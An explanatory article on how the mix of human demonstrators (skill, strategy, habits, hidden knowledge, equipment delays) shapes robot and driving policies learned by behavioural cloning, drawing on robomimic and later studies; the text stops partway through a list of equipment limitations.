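# How the makeup of the demonstrator pool shapes what imitation-learned agents do

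## How many demonstrators become one learned policy

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot arm, a car, a chess program, a chatbot) learns a task by copying recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Most people can fold a towel while a computer records them, but few could write down the rules for doing it, and a numerical score for good folding is hard to devise without loopholes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, adds that learning by trial and error instead can be costly or unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of imitation learning in cars back to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that turned camera images into steering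 commands.

An agent that copies what people did can also copy how they did it, including their clumsiness and habits. How much of this carries over depends on who the demonstrators were and how training combines their recordings.

A robot arm can learn to put mugs on a rack by imitating a person who steers it remotely with a hand controller (teleoperation). As the person steers, a computer logs what the cameras show and which movement the person commands, many times a second. The person is the demonstrator, and each mug placed is one demonstration. If several people share the work, they make up the demonstrator pool. A training program uses their logs to produce a policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The policy is usually written as π(a|s), the probability that it takes action a in situation s.

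Behavioural cloning is the simplest and most common way to turn the logs into a policy. The training program splits every demonstration into single steps, each pairing a situation with the action the demonstrator took in it. It then adjusts a neural network until the network predicts the action from the situation, much as one trains an image classifier to predict "cat" from a photograph. The program scores the network on how closely it matches the demonstrator's actions, good or bad, and never checks whether the mug ended up on the rack.

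Writing on imitation learning often refers to "the expert", which implies a single, skilled demonstrator. Gammelli and colleagues allow for a mixture of several experts, and they warn that imitation may give disappointing results if the demonstrated behaviour is poor or inconsistent. Mixed pools are attractive because recordings from a mix of experts and amateurs cost less than recordings from experts alone, as Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) point out in *VILD*, a paper on learning from demonstrators of unequal ability.

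### Each demonstrator's share

Behavioural cloning normally minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded steps. This term is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the person did. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, minimising this average amounts to matching the distribution of actions in the data. So predicting what a policy cloned from a pool of demonstrators will do requires knowing how the pool's actions are distributed in each situation.

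That takes one line of probability. Some demonstrator i recorded the step, and demonstrator i has his or her own policy πᵢ. The training data do not tell the network who was at the controls, so the network learns the sum over everyone who might have been:

π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s)

Here wᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's share of the recorded steps in situation s, and the shares in each situation add up to 1. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) gives the formula in this form as the best an observer with infinite data could do. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses the same mixture for data from several unknown policies.

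Because the weights count steps, operators who take longer per demonstration get more weight. Suppose two operators each supply 50 demonstrations of the mug task. One needs 100 steps per mug and the other needs 300. The first contributes 5,000 steps and the second 15,000, so the slower operator supplies 75% of the training data with half of the demonstrations. Slowness and low skill tend to go together. In the robot data that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues collected for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the less proficient operators' demonstrations took longer. Unless someone corrects for this, a pool with equal numbers of demonstrations from each person therefore gives more weight to its slower and probably less skilled members.

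The slow operator's 75% share is an average over situations. Suppose both operators take 50 steps to reach the mug and spend the rest of the time gripping and placing it. Each then supplies half of the reaching steps. Gripping and placing take the fast operator 50 steps per mug and the slow one 250, so the slow operator supplies 83% of those steps. If only the slow operator ever knocks a mug over, all the steps next to a fallen mug come from that operator. The policy can therefore learn a brisk reach from both operators and almost all of its fumbling from the slow one.

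The same counting problem arises between parts of a task. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show that when each behaviour occurs in its own set of situations, the training objective is the sum of each behaviour's mismatch weighted by its share of the data. A network of limited capacity then fits the common behaviour well at the expense of the rare one, however important the rare one is. Balancing the recordings may not balance the training samples. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes simulated driving recordings that were balanced by manoeuvre, but 89% of the training samples were still straight driving because the car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching and leaving the junction.

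Under the formula, the clone draws a new action at every step, which amounts to picking a demonstrator afresh each time, whereas a human demonstrator remains the same person throughout a task. If one operator lifts mugs by the handle and another by the rim, and their hands pass through the same space on the way, a clone in that space can set off for the handle, switch to the rim and switch back. The clone may therefore be useless even though both operators were competent. Zhan and colleagues use this effect to defend against copying, by training groups of policies that each do the job tolerably while a clone of the group does it badly. A policy that observes its own recent movements is less prone to this switching, because those movements indicate which plan is under way, and the weights shift towards the demonstrators who began that way. Predicting a short run of actions at once also helps,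 because the policy then keeps to one plan for at least that long.

### Average actions and whole distributions

The mixture formula describes a policy that gives every action in the data its proper probability. Many policies are cruder and output a single action per situation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) calls these regression policies and the first kind generative policies. A regression policy is usually trained to minimise squared error, the square of the distance between its action and the demonstrator's. The action that minimises this error is the mean of the actions recorded in that situation.

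If an obstacle is in the way, half the pool might steer 30 degrees left around it and the other half 30 degrees right. A policy that outputs 0 degrees misses every recorded action by 30 degrees, for an average squared error of 900. A policy that always goes right matches half the recordings and misses the other half by 60 degrees, for an average of 1,800. Training to minimize squared error therefore produces a policy that outputs 0 degrees and steers straight into the obstacle, which no demonstrator did. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tests this situation on a robot, with 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, split equally between the two sides. Training on absolute error instead of squared error gives the median action, so with a 60–40 split the policy always takes the majority's side.

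A generative policy avoids the collision by going left about half the time and right about half the time. This takes little extra work for chess moves or words, because the network can output a probability for each option. Continuous movements require more complex methods. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast direct regression, which they call simple but prone to averaging, with methods such as diffusion, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into one plausible action.

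The obstacle is a standard teaching example, but it is less clear how often real data look like it. Datres and colleagues detected little of this ambiguity in the standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression remains competitive. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of generative policies on common benchmarks to design features other than the ability to represent several possible actions. This is plausibly because two recorded situations are rarely identical, and a small difference in the arm's position may already reveal which side the demonstrator has chosen. Averaging is a problem when the situation leaves the choice open, but a mixed pool of demonstrators does not always produce such situations.

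### How demonstrators differ

Whether pooling demonstrators does harm depends on how they differ. If some go left and others go right, averaging their actions produces a bad action between the two, but if they all aim unsteadily at the same target, averaging reduces their errors.

Skill is how reliably and quickly someone gets the task done. According to Mandlekar and colleagues, differences in skill show up in robot data as large variations in demonstration length, noisy movement, and mistakes such as missed grasps. The same person may be quick at reaching but poor at inserting, and some methods that estimate skill from the data, such as the one in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), can let the estimate vary with the situation.

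Equally skilled demonstrators can still use different strategies. One may grasp an object by the handle and another by the rim, or one may go left and another right. Tangkaratt and colleagues insist on distinguishing strategy from skill because the remedies differ. A pool with several good strategies needs a policy that keeps them separate, while a pool of unequal skill needs some way to give the weaker demonstrators less weight.

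Individual error is a mistake that varies from one demonstrator to the next. If eight operators aim for the middle of the handle and each misses slightly in a different direction, their average lies close to the middle. If the misses are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of operators. A generative policy instead reproduces the scatter, including bad misses, as often as they occurred, unless its designers make it favour its most probable actions (low-temperature sampling).

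A shared habit is behaviour that most of the pool has in common, and pooling cannot cancel it. If all eight operators trained under the same supervisor and lift every mug far higher than necessary, each πᵢ contains the high lift, and so does any weighted sum of them. Collecting more recordings from the same people does not remove it. If only six of the eight lift too high and the shares are equal, a generative policy lifts too high about 75% of the time. A policy that always takes the most probable action suppresses rare slips, but in this case it lifts too high every time.

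The distinction between individual error and shared habit matters for any attempt to correct a pool's demonstrations mathematically. Tangkaratt and colleagues model every demonstrator as intending the same good action and executing a noisy version of it, with more noise for the less skilled. This suits individual error well, but it doesn't obviously help with a shared habit, because when everyone's actions are skewed the same way, the recordings alone don't show how the intended action differs from the habit.

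Local convention is behaviour that is correct in one place and wrong in another, such as driving on the left. It resembles a shared habit within a region and a difference of strategy across regions. When a pool spans several places, the mixture formula describes the result fairly well. If the observation reveals the location, through road markings or the script on signs, the weights shift to the local demonstrators and the policy can follow the local rule. Otherwise, the conventions blend. Rahmani and colleagues report limited generalisation across regions and driving cultures in models that also learn from recorded traffic, but to predict where road users will go next.

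Demonstrators may also know things the agent cannot observe. An operator beside the table sees that a mug is cracked and sets it aside, while the robot's camera shows an ordinary mug. The data then contain two different actions for what looks to the robot like the same situation. A generative policy trained on these data will set mugs aside about as often as the operator did, but it cannot tell which ones are cracked. The missing information can also be in the operator's memory. Mandlekar and colleagues observe that people's actions depend partly on their past actions and the control device, not only on what is in front of them.

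The demonstrator's identity is one of these hidden factors. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats it as a confounder, meaning an unrecorded cause that affects both sides of an apparent relationship. The demonstrator influences both which situations arise and which actions follow, so a policy can learn a link between the two that comes partly from the mix of people. For example, jerky movements may be more common when mugs are near the edge of the table only because the operator who moves jerkily keeps pushing them there.

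### Compounding error

The discussion so far concerns situations that the demonstrators visited, but a deployed policy also reaches situations they did not. For example, a small mistake puts a robot arm a centimetre away from any position in the recordings. Because the policy has no training data for that position, its next prediction is slightly worse, and the arm moves further off. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets once it acts for itself.

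In the worst case, the number of extra bad steps a policy takes can grow with the square of the task's length, a general result that Kieto credits to the researchers Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the policy's error rate per step in situations typical of the demonstrators, and T the number of steps in the task. If the policy recovered at once from every mistake, it would take εT bad steps on average. If it never recovered, a mistake at step t would also spoil the remaining T − t steps, for an average total of roughly εT²/2. Kieto notes that a car making 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a one-minute drive. With one error per 10,000 decisions, the car would average 0.12 bad decisions in that minute if it recovered immediately and about 70 if it never recovered. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. Many mistakes are harmless or easy to correct,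 but the worst case explains how a policy can predict its demonstrators' actions very accurately on recorded data and still fail at the task.

A copied mistake can have a much larger effect than the original. An operator who nudges a mug off balance usually steadies it within a second. The cloned agent may learn the nudge, which is common in the data, but not the steadying, which depends on details of the wobble that hardly any recording contains. One remedy, DAgger, lets the agent act, has an expert give the right action for each situation the agent reached, and adds those answers to the training data.

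Differences in skill among demonstrators probably have both good and bad effects on compounding error. Tangkaratt and colleagues expect unequal skill to make it worse, because experts and amateurs visit very different situations. But a pool of flawless operators would provide no demonstrations of how to recover from a mistake, such as picking up a mug after knocking it over.

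## Robot arms taught by six operators of unequal skill

Comparing what robots learn from strong and weak operators requires recordings of both doing the same tasks with the same equipment. Mandlekar and colleagues collected such recordings from six people in 2021. They trained policies on each skill group separately and in combination, and released the data and code as robomimic. The recordings are still in use, though the policies are dated. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), a paper on repairing flawed robot data, tests its method on demonstrations that come half from the best group and half from the worst.

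### The operators, the tasks and the learners

The operators moved simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser. Mandlekar and colleagues classed two of them as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). Each operator recorded 50 successful demonstrations per task, for a total of 300 per task. Separately, one proficient operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task.

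The main comparison by skill uses two tasks. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which demands more precision. The worse operators took an average of 357 steps (about 18 seconds) to place the nut, while the better ones took 185 (about 9 seconds). The study also includes Transport, in which one arm hands a hammer to another. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the project, Transport needed two operators, one per arm, so some of its demonstrations combine two skill levels.

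Plain behavioural cloning (BC) chooses each action from the current observation alone. BC-RNN also uses a summary of recent steps, which its recurrent neural network carries forward.

The researchers also tried offline reinforcement learning, which uses the same fixed recordings but adds a reward for completing the task. These methods estimate the future reward from each action and favour those with high estimates. In principle this suits a pool of mixed skill, because the policy does not have to copy the poor actions. The study used two standard methods, BCQ and CQL, which differ in how they avoid overrating actions missing from the recordings.

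During training, each policy attempted the task 50 times at regular checkpoints. The table gives the percentage success rate at the best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs. These policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images.

| Demonstrator pool | Demonstrations | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
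| Okay | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 72.0 | 95.3 |
| Better | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 74.7 | 98.7 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

On Square, BC succeeded more than twice as often with the better operators' data as with the worse operators'. On Can, BC-RNN succeeded almost as often with the worse operators' data as with the better operators'. How much operator skill matters therefore depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

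Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered BC's success rate on Square from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised BC-RNN's from 66.0% to 73.3%. The rise is less certain than the fall because BC-RNN's three runs on the mixture varied by about 6 points. However, BC-RNN also improved on both tasks when the worse operators' demonstrations were added to the okay operators'. BC improved slightly with that addition, so its loss was less consistent than BC-RNN's gain.

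Offline reinforcement learning did badly. On Square, BCQ reached 32.0% with the better operators' data but only 15.3% when the worse operators' data was added. CQL stayed below 3% for every group and every pair of groups. One possible reason is that every demonstration in these pools ended in success, so the reward differs between good and bad operators only in how soon it arrives.

A further test suggests that explanation is incomplete. One experienced operator recorded 100 successful placements of the can and 100 attempts that ended with tossing it out of the workspace. Despite this clear contrast, BCQ scored 44.7% and CQL 6.0%, both below plain BC at 64.0%. On cube-lifting data generated by partly trained programs, however, BCQ beat BC by 26 points. Something about human recordings seems to make these methods perform poorly, but the study does not identify what.

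BC-RNN learned Can almost perfectly from 100 good demonstrations, but scored only 70.0% when the training data also included the 100 failures in which the can was tossed. The worse operators' slow but successful demonstrations did not hurt its performance on the same task. Because robomimic kept only these operators' successes, it probably understates the damage that an unfiltered pool of novices would do.

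### What memory may contribute

In robomimic's standard settings, BC-RNN's memory covers ten steps, or half a second, and then resets. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reuses these settings for new tests. Half a second is too short to retain a strategy from the start of a task, but long enough to capture the arm's speed and direction. Since speed is also the clearest difference between the groups, half a second of movement may be enough to shift the mixture weights towards the operators who move that way.

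This would explain why memory raised success on Square by about 5 points with one operator's data and about 25 with data from six. It cannot be the whole explanation, because memory also raised success on Transport from 17.3% to 71.3% with data from a single pair of operators, both proficient. Any operator's actions depend on their own past actions, and long tasks give that dependence more chances to matter. Extra information about movement does not always help. When Mandlekar and colleagues added velocity and joint readings to BC-RNN's inputs, success fell by about half or more, which they tentatively attribute to overfitting.

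BC-RNN's memory helped it on mixed pools, and so did being a generative policy, which doesn't have to average two different good actions. When the researchers made it output a single action instead, success on the multi-operator data dropped substantially, with a 58% relative drop on Transport.

### Quality against quantity

The mixed pool of better and worse operators has 200 demonstrations, while the better pool has only 100. BC-RNN's improvement therefore shows that adding 100 weak demonstrations helps. It does not show that weak demonstrations are as good as strong ones, or that variety in skill is useful in itself.

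The original results give a rough estimate of the difference. BC-RNN scored 67.3% on Square with half of the proficient operator's data, about the same as with the better pool. Adding another 100 demonstrations from the proficient operator raised the score by 17 points. Adding 100 demonstrations to the better pool raised its score by 7 points when they came from the worse operators and by 8 when they came from the okay operators. The comparison is imperfect because the proficient data come from one person and the better pool from two.

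The reported success rates are also uncertain because each comes from the policy's best checkpoint. Training ran for 2,000 epochs with a test every 50, so each figure is the highest of 40 scores. If a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout, its best score in 40 independent tests of 50 attempts each would be about 65% by luck. Choosing the best score inflates every pool's middling results, so the comparisons between pools are more trustworthy than the success rates themselves. In practice, nobody can test 40 versions of a policy on a real robot before choosing one. When Mandlekar and colleagues instead used the final version, or the one that best predicted held-out actions, success rates were 10 to 100% lower in relative terms.

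In November 2026, Guo and colleagues controlled for dataset size. They trained BC-RNN on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations from the same two better and two worse operators, with up to 24 training runs per condition, and scored only the final checkpoint. According to the robomimic documentation, newer versions of the simulator may not reproduce the 2021 results exactly. When Guo and colleagues repeated the original protocol on a newer version, their success rates were within 6 points of the published ones on Square and within 7 on Can.

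One measure of the gap is the number of demonstrations each group needs for the same success rate. On the Square task, with the original limit of 25 seconds per attempt, the worse operators needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the better operators, or about 62 to match 40.

Most of that gap arose because policies trained on the worse operators were slower. With 100 demonstrations, they succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while policies trained on the better operators went only from 55% to 57%. The longer limit reduced the ratio of the better group's success rate to the worse group's from 1.55 to 1.11. On the Can task, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the worse operators' data there had faults that extra time did not make up for.

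The policies matched their operators' pace fairly closely. The worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the better ones to get from grasping the nut to placing it, and the policies trained on the worse operators took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the better ones. The worse operators let go and grasped again in about a fifth of their demonstrations, and their policies did so in 27% of attempts.

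The policies trained on the two worse operators seem to pause more than the operators did. Pauses took up 5% and 11% of the operators' recordings but 22% of the policies' running time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the policies' figure includes failed attempts, in which an arm may be stuck, and the recordings contain no failures.

#### The cost of mixing people

Mixing the groups made the demonstrations less useful overall. If each demonstration had remained as useful as it was in its own group, a half-and-half pool on Square would have needed to be 1.22 times as large as an all-better pool to match it. It actually needed to be 1.37 times as large, about 13% more than predicted. This excess hardly changed between time limits of 20 and 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the half-and-half policies did slightly worse than policies trained on the worse operators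 alone (47% versus 52%).

Slow operators get extra weight when training counts steps, and the worse operators supplied 66% of the training material in the half-and-half pool. But the excess remained when Guo and colleagues retrained the policies while drawing every demonstration equally often, so inconsistency between people seems the more likely cause. It appeared even within the better group, where policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on 40 from both. Some of the advantage of robomimic's single proficient operator may likewise come from consistency rather than skill.

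Weak demonstrations that already existed were still worth using. Adding 40 from the worse operators to 40 from the better ones helped as much as about 18 more from the better operators would have, so each added demonstration was worth less than half of a better one. Success rose in all four such additions, the smallest of which took the pool from 12 to 24 demonstrations and the largest from 40 to 80. BC-RNN's improvement in 2021 therefore holds up.

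The calculation changes if a team still has to pay for the recordings. A worse operator's demonstration took 1.93 times as long to record, and matching a better pool with worse operators required about three times as many hours. Guo and colleagues estimate that replacing better operators with worse ones saves money only if the worse ones earn less than a third as much per hour. The threshold is about a quarter for adding new demonstrations from worse operators to an existing better pool. Both figures assume the 25-second limit and no cost other than recording time.

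The skill labels are also coarse. Guo and colleagues estimated each operator's value from policies trained on 40 of that person's demonstrations. Compared with the average better operator, the two worse operators needed 1.41 and 2.53 times as many demonstrations, and the two okay operators needed 1.20 and 1.58 times as many. One "worse" operator was therefore more useful than one "okay" operator. With two people per group, the robomimic data cannot separate the effect of experience from individual differences.

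### Diffusion policies and larger models

Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement, have largely replaced BC-RNN as the standard for learning from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues ran a smaller test of one on Square, and it succeeded far more often than BC-RNN with either group's data. Within 25 seconds, it succeeded 75% of the time when trained on the better operators' data and 62% when trained on the worse operators'. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 76% and 75%. The policy trained on the worse operators' data was therefore about as reliable, but it still worked at their speed. The test was too small to settle whether mixing the groups still does extra harm.

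The gap between policies trained on skilled and less skilled operators was more persistent in a different task. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts steer a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. The experts succeeded in 90% of their trials, and the novices who saw the hand in its real shape, as the experts did, succeeded in 53%. The researchers then trained diffusion policies on an equal number of successful demonstrations, 100 from each group. Within 20 seconds, the policy trained on the experts succeeded in about 62% of attempts and the one trained on these novices in about 48%. With 30 seconds, the gap was still about 12 percentage points.

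The other novices saw the hand as dots at the joints and fingertips. One group, whose display highlighted only the thumb and index finger, collected the most successful demonstrations of any novice group. Of the policies trained on novice data, this group's performed worst within 20 seconds when the policies observed the whole scene as a point cloud, but best when they observed the positions of the dots and the mug. So the ranking of demonstrators can depend on what the policy observes. The experiment covers one task, and one of the four experts was the paper's first author.

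Operators can also correct a robot instead of demonstrating from scratch. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience each took over from a robot arm when it needed help hanging a mug, and the policy learned from their corrections. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of human intervention fell from 16.1 to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9% for another and from 16.4 to 14.7% for the third. These figures partly reflect how readily each person steps in, so they are weak evidence about skill, but the robot improved with all three operators.

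Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are much larger policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. Developers usually pretrain them on many tasks, then fine-tune them on a few demonstrations of the task they want. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how operators' habits affect one of these models, GO-1. The model predicts a short sequence of movements from each camera view. If one operator moves twice as fast as another, the data pairs the same view with sequences that cover different distances, and the model has to fit both.

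Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed for each view, then stretched or compressed the recorded runs to match it. This kept the original paths, including different routes to the same goal. Using the adjusted runs in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score on four real tasks, such as pouring water and folding shorts, from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1. Matching that gain by adding pretraining data took 2.5 times as much data. The operators who recorded this dataset were skilled, so differences in pace can do harm even when everyone is competent. That is consistent with the worse results from mixing people on Square, although Guo and colleagues did not test whether evening out the speeds would remove the problem.

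Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) pretrained three VLAs on 5,000 crowdsourced simulated demonstrations of uneven quality, then fine-tuned them on 24 other tasks. Their paper, *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, gives the clearest evidence of how the quality and quantity of demonstrations affect large models.

The three models succeeded in 8.8, 2.5 and 6.2% of attempts with fine-tuning alone, and in 57.4, 5.1 and 25.8% when they were first trained by plain cloning on the unsorted demonstrations.

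For two of the three models, information about quality added much less than plain cloning on unsorted data had. Yan and colleagues scored each demonstration by how steadily it progressed towards the goal, gave the model that score as a label during pretraining, and asked for the highest quality at test time. This raised success by about 0.6, 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Only the second model gained more from the labels than from plain cloning, which had added less than 3 points. For the two models tested this way, pretraining on the higher-scoring half of the demonstrations still beat pretraining on a random half, by 1.1 and 5.8 points. The large gain from unsorted data probably came partly from pretraining and test tasks sharing the same simulated robot and objects.

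*π0.7* (2026) applies the same idea to a large general-purpose robot model. Its training data includes weak demonstrations and failures, labelled for speed, overall quality and mistakes, so that users can request fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

Quality seems to matter more in the final stage, when a developer adapts a pretrained model with few demonstrations. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition, concludes that quality can be as important as quantity at this stage. Several teams in the competition dropped or reweighted demonstrations. However, dropping a whole clumsy demonstration may also remove one of the few examples of recovering from a mistake.

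## Robots that repeat their operators' detours and rely on what only the operator saw

A successful demonstration can still contain movements the task did not need. If the video lags behind the robot, the operator may overshoot a block, wait for the picture to catch up and then move back. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to imitate the wait and the correction along with the grasp.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) at the robot maker AgiBot measured how much of this extra movement carries over to the policy. The team draws on records of 207,030 hours of data collection, but its training experiments are much smaller, so their results are not backed by all of those hours.

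### Detours and rough movement

In the first experiment, a two-armed robot had to move a block with its right arm and then do the same with its left. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on four sets of 100 demonstrations, in which 0, 20, 50 or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, the demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, a common measure of rough movement).

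| Measure | Source | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path (m) | Demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path (m) | Policy | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Demonstrations | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Policy | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Brief slowdowns per 10 runs | Demonstrations | 23.0 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
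| Brief slowdowns per 10 runs | Policy | 24.0 | 23.3 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Time to final release (s) | Policy | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

The demonstrators' average path grew by 21.5 cm from the cleanest set to the one with the most detours, and the policy's grew by 19.4 cm. The policy reproduced about 90% of the added distance but only about 45% of the added jerk. It also took 29% longer to finish. The policies trained on 50% and 80% detours slowed down more often than their demonstrators, although the increase was irregular. Even the policy trained on clean data took a path 11 cm longer than its demonstrators', so some of the inefficiency came from the policy itself.

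The 90% figure is a ratio of two small differences, and it may not hold elsewhere. The Maniformer team acknowledges that its training experiments cover few tasks, one policy model and one way of representing actions, and that some used a single training run. The finding that detours lengthen the policy's path is better supported, because the path grew with every increase in the share of detours.

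With 20% detours, the policy's jerk had barely changed, but the task already took 3.3 seconds longer. π0.5 predicts a short run of movements at a time, and the jump in velocity between one run and the next also rose, from 36% of the previous velocity to 58%. The team suspects that pauses and corrections make the demonstrated actions for the same situation more varied, so consecutive predictions match less well. A policy trained on several operators can switch between their plans for much the same reason.

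The study does not explain why the policy smoothed the roughness but kept the route. One possible reason is that jerk mostly reflects small, quick corrections. For a back-and-forth movement of size A that repeats f times a second, the peak jerk is A(2πf)³. A 1-millimetre tremor that repeats five times a second therefore has 20 times the peak jerk of a 5-centimetre sway that takes two seconds, though it adds little to the path of a moving hand. The timing and direction of such small corrections probably vary from one demonstration to the next, like other individual errors, so a network trained on 100 demonstrations has little to predict them from.

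A detour lasts longer and takes the arm well off the direct route. Most of the recordings that pass through the same spot are detours too, so the training data there mostly show the detour continuing. One wrong turn can therefore be enough for the robot to reproduce the whole detour.

Robots also learn their operators' pace, and training on only the fastest recordings may do little to change it. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, trained a policy on only the fastest 22% of the demonstrations in DROID, a large collection of teleoperated robot data. Those demonstrations were 1.5 times as fast as the full collection, but the policy moved only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the full collection.

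Keeping every demonstration's path but changing its timing worked better than training only on the quickest demonstrations. On a real robot that stacked cups, retiming cut the average time from 6.0 to 4.4 seconds without lowering the success rate of 29 in 30. A policy trained only on the quickest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts. Retiming removes pauses but not detours, because it keeps the path.

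### Choices that depend on what the operator knows

In its second experiment, the Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's initial view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways, then tested each resulting policy 30 times.

| How the operator knew where the block was | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
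|---|---|---|
| Stood in the scene and saw it directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view, but knew the position beforehand | 53% | 40% |
| Searched with the robot's camera before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

In the first two conditions, the operators knew which arm to use, but the policies trained on their demonstrations did no better than chance. As with the cracked mug that only the operator can recognise, the camera's view is the same whichever action is right, so the policy can learn only how often the operators used each arm. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because none of them shows where the block is.

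In the second condition, giving operators the same view as the robot did not solve the problem, because they acted on prior knowledge that the camera had not recorded. In the third, the operator made the robot lean over and look before reaching. The recording then showed the block before the choice of arm, and the policy learned to look first too.

The second and third conditions differ by 47 percentage points, which is large even for 30 trials each (the team's 95% confidence interval is 27 to 64 points). The effect on the rest of the task is less clear. If every attempt with the wrong arm failed, the three policies succeeded in 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 attempts with the correct arm, so searching seems to have fixed the choice of arm but not the grasp.

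Leaning over to look also lengthens a demonstration, as a detour does, so a team that removed every slow or roundabout demonstration could delete the movement that made the choice learnable. The Maniformer paper recommends keeping movements that gather information and removing those that only compensate for the equipment.

In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the term "observation mismatch" for the difference between what the operator sees and what the robot learns from. They mounted a camera on a spare robot arm, which served as a neck. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, the operator saw the scene as the camera captured it and steered the camera by moving their head. The system recorded these head movements, so the policy could learn where to look as well as how to move its hands.

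Xiong and colleagues recorded a moving camera, a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras during the same demonstrations, so they could change what the policy saw without changing the operators' behaviour. Across three tasks with hidden objects, policies using only the moving camera had a success rate about 45 percentage points higher than those using the chest and wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the moving one lowered success by about 18 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the moving camera already showed everything the operator had relied on, and that the extra views mostly added distraction. Each policy had only 10 or 20 test runs per task, so the smaller difference is less certain.

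#### A demonstrator that knows too much

The same problem arises when the demonstrator is a program. Developers of simulated self-driving cars often use an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator. They then train a policy that has only cameras and other sensors to imitate it. The program may brake for a pedestrian hidden from the policy's sensors, or use a car's exact speed to pull out in front of it. Pulling out can be dangerous for a policy that has to estimate that speed.

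Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, limited the expert program to hazards and traffic lights within the policy's camera view. They also made it more cautious where the policy would be uncertain, for example by slowing down at night and in heavy rain. The expert's driving score stayed the same. On routes of about two kilometres, the policy trained on it improved from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, a score that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. On routes of about 150 metres, it improved only from 83.6 to 84.9.

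Because the demonstrator was a program, Nguyen and colleagues could change its information and its caution without changing the amount of data or the places it covered. The result shows that a policy can learn much more from one demonstrator than from another with the same score, but not how much information and caution each contributed, because both were changed at once.

### Habits of the person and effects of the equipment

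A policy that repeats a detour may be copying a limitation of the robot its operator had to use. The Maniformer team tested several such limitations:

- **Delay:** In simulation, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a 2-centimetre target with no added delay. They took about 26 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds and about 62 seconds with an extra 800.
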